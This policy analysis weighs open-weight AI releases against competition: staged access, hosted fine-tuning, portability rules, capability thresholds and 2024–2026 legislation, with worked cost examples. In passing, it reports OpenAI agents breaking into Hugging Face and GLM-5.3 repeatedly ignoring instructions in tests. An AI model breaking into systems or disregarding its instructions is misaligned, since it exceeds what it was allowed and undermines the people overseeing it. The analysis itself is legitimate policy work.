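If a developer can't remove a dangerous ability, it can limit who gets the model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends widening access step by step, through monitored APIs, fine-tuning on the developer's servers and vetted access for defenders. At each step the developer would choose the most open option the evidence supports. The company, an American start-up that publishes open-weight models, warns that the steps have to be quick, or defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

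Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and then more people got access, including through the API. Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The process was short, and Anthropic still judged the published model a major risk. Staging gives a developer time to discover dangers and defenders time to prepare, but it prevents a harmful release only if the developer is willing to stop the release.

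Staged release can cost start-ups money. In the earlier example, a good open model lowered the contract checker's maximum bill from $40,000 a month to $27,000. If no other usable model exists, a three-month delay could cost it up to 3 × $13,000 = $39,000. After the delay, it gets everything a normal release would have given it.

Vetted access does much less for competition. It lets researchers look for hidden flaws and defenders repair their software, but most start-ups do neither kind of work. The developer also chooses who gets access, and well-known organisations are easier to approve than a volunteer programmer or a two-person company. A security firm without access would have to compete with approved firms that have a better model.

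A developer could also let approved users download the weights. A hospital could then keep patient records on its own machines, and the developer couldn't switch off the hospital's copy. But the developer would lose control of every copy, and a single leak would make the weights public. The arrangement is therefore suitable for a few trusted institutions but risky for thousands of start-ups.

Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is the closest substitute for what most start-ups do with open weights. The start-up uploads its examples and gets a customised model without paying for the original training. The developer can inspect the examples, monitor how the customer uses the model and close the account. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), customers could fine-tune its Inkling model there or download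 the full weights from Hugging Face. A customer who dislikes Tinker's prices can therefore use Inkling elsewhere, which isn't possible with a closed model customised on its developer's servers.

| Approach | Lower entry cost | Several suppliers | Protection from being cut off | Control of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Yes, after a delay | Once the weights are public | Once the weights are public | Once the weights are public |
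| Vetted access on the developer's servers | Only for approved users | No | No | No, the developer can see requests |
| Download for approved users | Only for approved users | Only if the developer approves several hosts | Yes, for copies they already have | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, at the developer's price | Usually one, or a few licensed hosts | No | No, the developer can see the examples |

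Licensing a model to several hosts, as Anthropic does, helps if one host has an outage or drops a customer. But it may not lower the price, and the developer can still withdraw the model from all of them.

Engineers are looking for ways to give customers more control of their data without handing over a freely usable model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a split model, with one part on the customer's device and the rest on the developer's server. The two parts must communicate for every token, which slows the answers, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the part on the server. Developers could also make a model run only on approved, secure hardware. This could keep a hospital's records inside the hospital, but the equipment might be too expensive for a small company. Running a model while it stays encrypted is so far practical only for models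 with tens of millions of weights, far too few for a modern assistant.

### Making closed suppliers behave

Competition authorities could pursue most of their aims without asking anyone to publish weights. In their joint statement, Vestager and colleagues promised to scrutinise lock-in and warned that a supplier that trains its models on business customers' data could expose commercially sensitive information. A regulator could forbid that, and could also impose a duty to serve, make switching easier, or stop cloud companies from favouring their own models.

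#### A duty to serve

A duty to serve would require a powerful supplier to sell API access to its rivals on fair terms. There is a precedent from 1912, when the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit competing railways on reasonable terms. But American courts rarely impose such a duty, so imposing one would probably take a new law or a remedy in a case the government had already won.

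"Fair" is hard to define. If the rule requires only equal treatment, a supplier can charge every contract-checking company $40,000 a month and still comply, even if start-ups can't afford it. A price cap would protect start-ups more, but a regulator would have to decide how much of the training cost each customer should pay. If it set the cap too low, developers would have less reason to train the next model.

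A supplier must also be able to refuse someone who is trying to build a weapon, but it could use that power as an excuse to drop a competitor. The competition authorities said they would closely examine any claim that making products work together requires sacrifices in privacy or security. A sensible duty to serve would give a rejected customer written reasons, an independent appeal and, unless the danger is urgent, notice before the service ends. People worried about misuse would lose very little, because the supplier could still suspend a dangerous account immediately.

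#### Easier switching

Portability means a customer can move its data and software to another supplier without starting again. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch. A similar rule for AI models could require common API formats and let customers export their fine-tuning examples and records.

Suppose a second closed developer offers the contract checker an equally good model for $25,000 a month. Rewriting and retesting the software costs $60,000, or $5,000 a month over a year, so leaving costs $30,000. If common formats cut the work to $12,000, or $1,000 a month, leaving costs $26,000:

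$25,000 new supplier + $1,000 switching = $26,000

That is slightly better protection than the $27,000 the start-up got from an open model. It depends on a second supplier wanting the business and not raising its own price. Common formats would also make switching to an open model cheaper, so portability is useful whether or not developers publish weights. The start-up can't take a customised closed model with it, though. It can take its examples to the new supplier, but has to train and test again.

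#### Limits on favouring one's own models

A cloud company that owns or has invested in a model can put it at the top of its catalogue, bundle it with other services or reserve scarce chips for it. A rule against self-preferencing would require the company to offer competing models on the same terms. This addresses the CMA's concern that cloud platforms could control which models reach customers. It would also help open models, since a start-up gains little from free weights if the only cloud provider it can afford pushes customers strongly towards a different model.

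Regulators would find some violations hard to prove. If Amazon says it has no spare chips for a competitor's model, an outsider can't easily tell whether that is true. A stricter rule would bar companies from owning both cloud services and models, but breakups are rare and slow.

### What only downloadable weights can provide

These remedies could bring a start-up lower prices, a choice of suppliers and some warning before a service ends. But they all rely on a supplier continuing to operate and a regulator enforcing the rules. When the American government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a duty to serve would not have helped Anthropic's customers, because the government itself had ordered the restriction. A company with its own copy of a model could have kept working.

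Similarly, a law can punish a supplier for misusing a bank's private records, but a bank that runs the model itself doesn't have to rely on that law. Downloaded weights also work in places without a reliable internet connection. A patient group or a small language community can adapt them without convincing a company that the project is worth supporting.

Withholding the weights would also limit who can study a model. A developer can invite a few researchers to examine the model's internal workings, but it is unlikely to invite its harshest critics. Tse and colleagues point out that publishing the weights lets a much broader group, including regulators and civil society, check the developer's claims.

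Open weights can help new developers train models. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. Closed suppliers commonly forbid customers from training competing models on their output, so a duty to serve would help these developers train models only if it overrode those terms.

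## Capability thresholds as a settlement

Most open models can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, so a rule could restrict only the few that might. Under a capability threshold, a developer may publish any model that tests below a set level of dangerous ability. Above that level, the developer must either prove that its safeguards work or keep the weights private. This would deny attackers the models that could help them most, while leaving start-ups nearly all the open models they use today.

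*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a rule based on capability would be easier to justify in law than one aimed at openness itself, because regulators usually care about foreseeable harm.

### One model goes through a rule

This invented rule is about hacking:

| Part | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who wants to publish a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
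| Which test | Build working exploits for 40 unfamiliar software flaws, after testers have removed the model's refusals and trained it further |
| What level | Success on 40% of the flaws |
| Who decides | A government laboratory, within six weeks |
| What follows | Below the level, the developer may publish. Otherwise it may sell access through an API but must keep the weights private |
| When the level changes | At a review every six months |

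A small company wants to publish a model called Heron, which took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. As the company built it, Heron exploits 12 of the 40 flaws in the test, or 30%. It exploits 15 after the testers remove its refusals, and 18, or 45%, after they train it further on hacking. Heron therefore fails, though it would have passed if the testers hadn't modified it. If the company had used a third as much computing power, nobody would have tested it.

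Forty flaws are also too few for a close decision:

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of flaws the model exploits and n is the number of flaws. For Heron the margin is about 16 percentage points, so its real success rate could be from 29% to 61%. Testers would need about 400 flaws to cut the margin to five points, and they would have to keep them all secret from developers.

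Heron's maker can still sell access through an API or publish a weaker version. At the next review, the laboratory might raise the threshold because defenders have caught up or because a foreign company has published a model just as good.

### What legislators have tried

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes an early draft that was closer to a capability threshold. That draft also covered smaller models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and it exempted developers who determined that their model couldn't cause massive harm.

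The final bill alarmed open developers because it would have required them to take reasonable care against disasters caused by modified copies of their models, unless someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying the copy. A company can't control those copies, so its lawyers might well have told it to stop publishing its models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a rule based on size could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. Because the bill never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have reduced open releases.

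Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a release. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it formalised what many leading companies already did and exempted smaller ones. Under SB 53, an open developer faces paperwork and possible fines, but not the responsibility for other people's copies of its model that SB 1047 would have imposed.

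Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which would stop companies like Amazon from hosting it but wouldn't stop criminals who already have a copy from using it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model generally takes on a provider's obligations only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power, so most start-ups that retrain models are exempt.

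Incident reports are a weak backup if a test misses something. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident seems to count only damage to physical property. On that reading, OpenAI wouldn't have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, though the Commission has tried to close the gap in its guidelines.

#### The bills of 2026

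Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lists the release of weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. A company that first sells a model through an API and later publishes its weights would then have to report on the risks again.

Large developers would choose their own danger thresholds. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A developer could then argue that its open model lowers prices, an opportunity the other rules don't clearly offer.

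If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it for 45 days, or for 90 days after a fuller finding, and could renew the longer order. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An order could interrupt a closed model at any time, but it would be of little use against an open one unless the Secretary issued it before the release.

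Anthropic has published two rather different proposals, the second by accident. In June, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed requiring developers of the largest models to test them and let qualified outsiders check the results. It offered several ways to block an unsafe model, including fines and a government lawsuit, and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong.

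The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, was weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public, as Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, but the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it.

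For open weights this is nearly useless, because the danger may not look imminent until people have downloaded the model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law.

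Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the act as pending in a House committee. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that some people in Washington thought only a third bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had any chance of passing before 2027.

#### Size and spending as stand-ins for danger

| Rule | Who is covered | What it can do to an open release |
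|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Make the developer answer for many modified copies |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Require published plans and reports |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Require tests and order a withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Suspend the model temporarily |
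| Anthropic's June framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use, depending on the option chosen |

All five decide who is covered mainly by computing power or money, which officials can measure before any testing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that frontier rules should depend more on the developer, for instance on its annual spending on research and computing power, than on the traits of any one model. This approach spares small companies, but it fits open models badly because some of the best come from companies that spend relatively little.

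DeepSeek's accounts for the first seven months of 2026 imply costs of about 1.19 billion yuan, or roughly $170 million. Unless its accounts leave out a great deal, DeepSeek falls well below both the spending and revenue limits in Anthropic's framework. Yet Anthropic said in July that all sufficiently capable models should go through mandatory testing. The framework suggests that a threshold based on capability might make sense later, but open-weight models already warrant one.

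### What companies have done

In February 2025, when Meta still published the weights of its best models, it wrote a threshold rule for itself. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a listed catastrophic scenario, Meta would stop developing it. If a model would significantly help with such a scenario without enabling it, Meta would keep it inside the company until safeguards reduced the risk. Meta could publish anything less dangerous. Because of the word "uniquely", the threshold for stopping development depended on what else attackers could get, and Meta decided which models had reached it.

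OpenAI applied its own rule to gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release in July for more safety tests, saying that OpenAI couldn't pull the weights back afterwards. Researchers made the model as dangerous as they could, but it stayed below the company's "High" level, and OpenAI published it on 5 August. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5. It treated the reasoning version as High in biology and sold access to it with extra safeguards, but did not release the weights. The threshold worked as designed, which meant that the stronger model stayed closed.

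A year later, Z.ai decided to delay the open release of a more dangerous model, GLM-5.3. Axios reported that on 14 August 2026 the company announced it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Concordia has worked with Z.ai on safety, so its assessment isn't entirely independent.

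Z.ai announced how long the review would take before it was over, which suggests that it expected to release the weights whatever its security partners found. Two weeks was also short, given that CAISI (2026) needed 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing that model. CAISI published its cyber assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to Fasano and colleagues, after the weights had become public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on 17 August that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but it also had direct experience of the risk, because its own models had just broken into Hugging Face.

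### A safe harbour in exchange for releases

A threshold permits a release but does not require one, and American developers often keep harmless models closed. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a trade to change this. The leading laboratories want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. They would get it if they agreed to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

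The schedule would help with Khan's worry about companies that release their models openly at first and later stop. Start-ups could plan around the next American release and would depend less on five or six Chinese suppliers. The evaluation would provide the capability threshold that people concerned about catastrophic misuse want.

The release schedule would have to be fast. Chinese open models match closed ones after about half a year, so a laboratory that published each model a year late would be releasing something worse than what DeepSeek or Moonshot already offered. A slow schedule would give OpenAI and Anthropic antitrust protection without exposing them to much new competition. They might also get that protection without releasing anything useful if every useful model failed the evaluation, so Congress would need to specify what happens in that case. Competition officials would also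 want strict limits on what the companies may discuss.

### Objections from the competition camp

If a full evaluation costs $5 million, it adds 10% to the cost of a model that took $50 million to train, but only 0.1% to the cost of one that took $5 billion. Mishcon de Reya likewise argues that testing burdens small open-source teams more than well-funded laboratories. Exempting less capable models removes most of this burden, but it doesn't help a small company that builds a very capable one. The government could pay for that company's tests.

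*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* discusses the broader worry about regulatory capture. Established developers know the most about testing models, so officials will ask for their help. A company that knows how its own models score can then argue for a threshold that suits it, perhaps one just below the capabilities of an open-weight competitor's next release. Mishcon de Reya thinks AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

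Private evaluators could have a conflict of interest, because Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and take payment from the developers they test. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A government laboratory has less reason to please developers, but it needs enough staff to run the tests. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make CAISI the government's leading evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists obligations without stating what must be in place first.

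The hardest objection to answer is that a threshold restricts open-weight models more than equally capable closed ones. If Heron and a closed model both score 45%, the closed model's developer can add filters, monitor its customers and stay in business. Heron's developer can't publish the weights, because it has no safeguard that reliably works after people download them. If all the best models eventually exceed the threshold, they will all be closed.

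How soon a capability threshold hurts customers depends on whether its test measures hacking or general ability. The figures from summer 2026 are encouraging. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, close to the 32% that CAISI had measured for Kimi K3. But the two models tied at 60 points on a broad index of useful work by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Claude Opus 5 at 63.

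A limit of 40% on ExploitBench would therefore have blocked GLM-5.3 but allowed Kimi K3, an open model that was equally good overall. Customers would have paid $0.84 per task for Kimi K3 instead of $0.68 for GLM-5.3, compared with $2.34 for Opus 5. The extra $0.16 is a small price for keeping a much better hacking tool out of circulation. Lowering the limit to 30% would have made a big difference to competition, because it would have blocked both models and left customers with GLM-5.2, which scored 53 on the broad index.

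A low threshold can also hurt defenders. If one had kept GLM-5.2 private, Hugging Face would have needed another model, or special permission from a closed developer, to investigate the break-in it suffered.

### Objections from the misuse camp

A test before release measures the model as the developer built it, but attackers can improve it afterwards. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, which raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so in principle anyone with enough chips and expertise could have done the same, which includes governments but probably not criminal gangs.

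*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also says that Z.ai set out to teach the model to find flaws and didn't intend for its ability to exploit them to grow so much. If developers can't predict what their own training will do, a rule shouldn't rely on their forecasts. Testers can instead train the model before they score it, as OpenAI did, and set the threshold some way below the point of real danger, though this margin will keep some harmless models private.

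Tests can also measure the wrong thing. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests separate from its simulated attacks. A rule based only on exploits would not cover that behavior or biological risks.

Foreign developers are a bigger gap. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems, and an American threshold wouldn't bind them. If the United States holds Heron back and Moonshot publishes an equally capable model a month later, attackers are delayed by a month, but an American supplier loses its product. Z.ai's two-week delay is some evidence that Chinese companies may accept limits voluntarily, though it is a very modest limit.

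Models also cross any fixed threshold quickly. The best open model's score on ExploitBench rose from about 24% in June to 32% in July and 54% in August, so if the limit had been set at 40% in June, an open model would have crossed it within two months. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a threshold is meant to catch models when they become dangerous. But later models will probably exceed it too, so the pressure to raise it will grow whether or not defenders are ready.

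The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but never lower them. Congress would have to pass another law to lower them. This is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so training a dangerous model may soon take fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's framework acknowledges this problem, and an early draft of SB 1047 tried to address it.

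### Three ways to set the limit

AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months was for hacking, but the lag in general ability seems similar. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. For customers, the lag measures how outdated their best open substitute is.

A fixed level stops open models at one point while closed models continue. If hacking and general ability improve together, then:

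lag = lag when the level starts to bind + months since then

A threshold set relative to existing open models allows any release that adds little to what attackers can already download. An American company could match Kimi K3, for example, but not do much better. If Chinese developers ignore the rule, the lag stays at four to seven months and American open models always follow Chinese ones. If everybody obeys, no developer can release a much more capable model, and the relative threshold works much like a fixed one. Small improvements would still be allowed, though, so risk could build up over many releases as the baseline moves.

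A delay postpones a model's release but doesn't prevent it. Z.ai's two-week delay added about half a month to the lag. A three-month delay that everyone obeyed would increase the lag to seven to ten months, close to its 2025 level.

The start-up that checks contracts can show what this means for prices. With a good open model it would pay its closed supplier up to $27,000 a month, including $4,000 for revenue it would lose by switching to a weaker model. Suppose that loss is $1,000 for every month of lag:

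highest bill = the smaller of $40,000 and ($23,000 + $1,000 × months of lag)

| Rule, one year after it starts to bind | Lag in months | Highest monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4–7 | $27,000–$30,000 |
| Fixed level, everyone obeys | 16–19 | $39,000–$40,000 |
| Relative level, foreign developers ignore it | 4–7 | $27,000–$30,000 |
| Two-week delay | 4.5–7.5 | $27,500–$30,500 |
| Three-month delay | 7–10 | $30,000–$33,000 |

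After 10 to 13 months, the lag reaches 17 months and the fixed level no longer protects the start-up. A customer with simpler needs would be protected for longer, since an old model may still check a contract well. The developer could also try to publish a version without the dangerous ability. This is plausible for biology, so a fixed level there might do little damage to competition, but a fixed level for hacking would eventually hold back the coding models that customers pay most for.

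The three-month delay costs the start-up up to $3,000 a month, and the real cost might be higher. In 2025, when the lag was six to ten months, closed developers rarely changed their prices. OpenAI's big price cut came in July 2026, after the lag had shrunk. Too much else changed in that year to say the shorter lag caused the cut, but the timing is a reason to be wary of long delays.

A cleverer delay would start the clock when defenders first get a closed model of the same ability:

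extra wait = head start promised to defenders − time they have already had

If defenders are promised six months and an open model is ready after four, its developer waits two more months before publishing. A developer whose model is ready after seven months can publish at once. The lag becomes six to seven months, and the start-up pays at most $29,000 to $30,000. This gives defenders a dependable minimum lag and costs customers very little.

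GLM-5.3 would have been a reasonable first case. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected defenders in early April. A six-month head start for defenders would have kept GLM-5.3's weights private until early October, about six weeks longer than Z.ai did. But only Anthropic's chosen partners had Mythos Preview, and a small hospital benefits only after somebody repairs the software it uses. Closed developers would also have to give many more defenders access; otherwise, they could delay their open competitors by sharing their own models late.
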